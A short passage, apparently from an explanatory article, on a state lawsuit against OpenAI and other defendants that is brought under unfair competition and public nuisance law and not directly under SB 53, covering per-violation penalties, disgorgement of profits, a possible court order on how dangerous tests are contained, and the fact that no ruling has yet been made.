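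The state is suing under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, not directly under SB 53. It wants each defendant to pay a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court to order the company to change its practices. Such an order could dictate how a developer must contain dangerous tests, which SB 53 leaves largely to the developer. No court has yet ruled on the claims.
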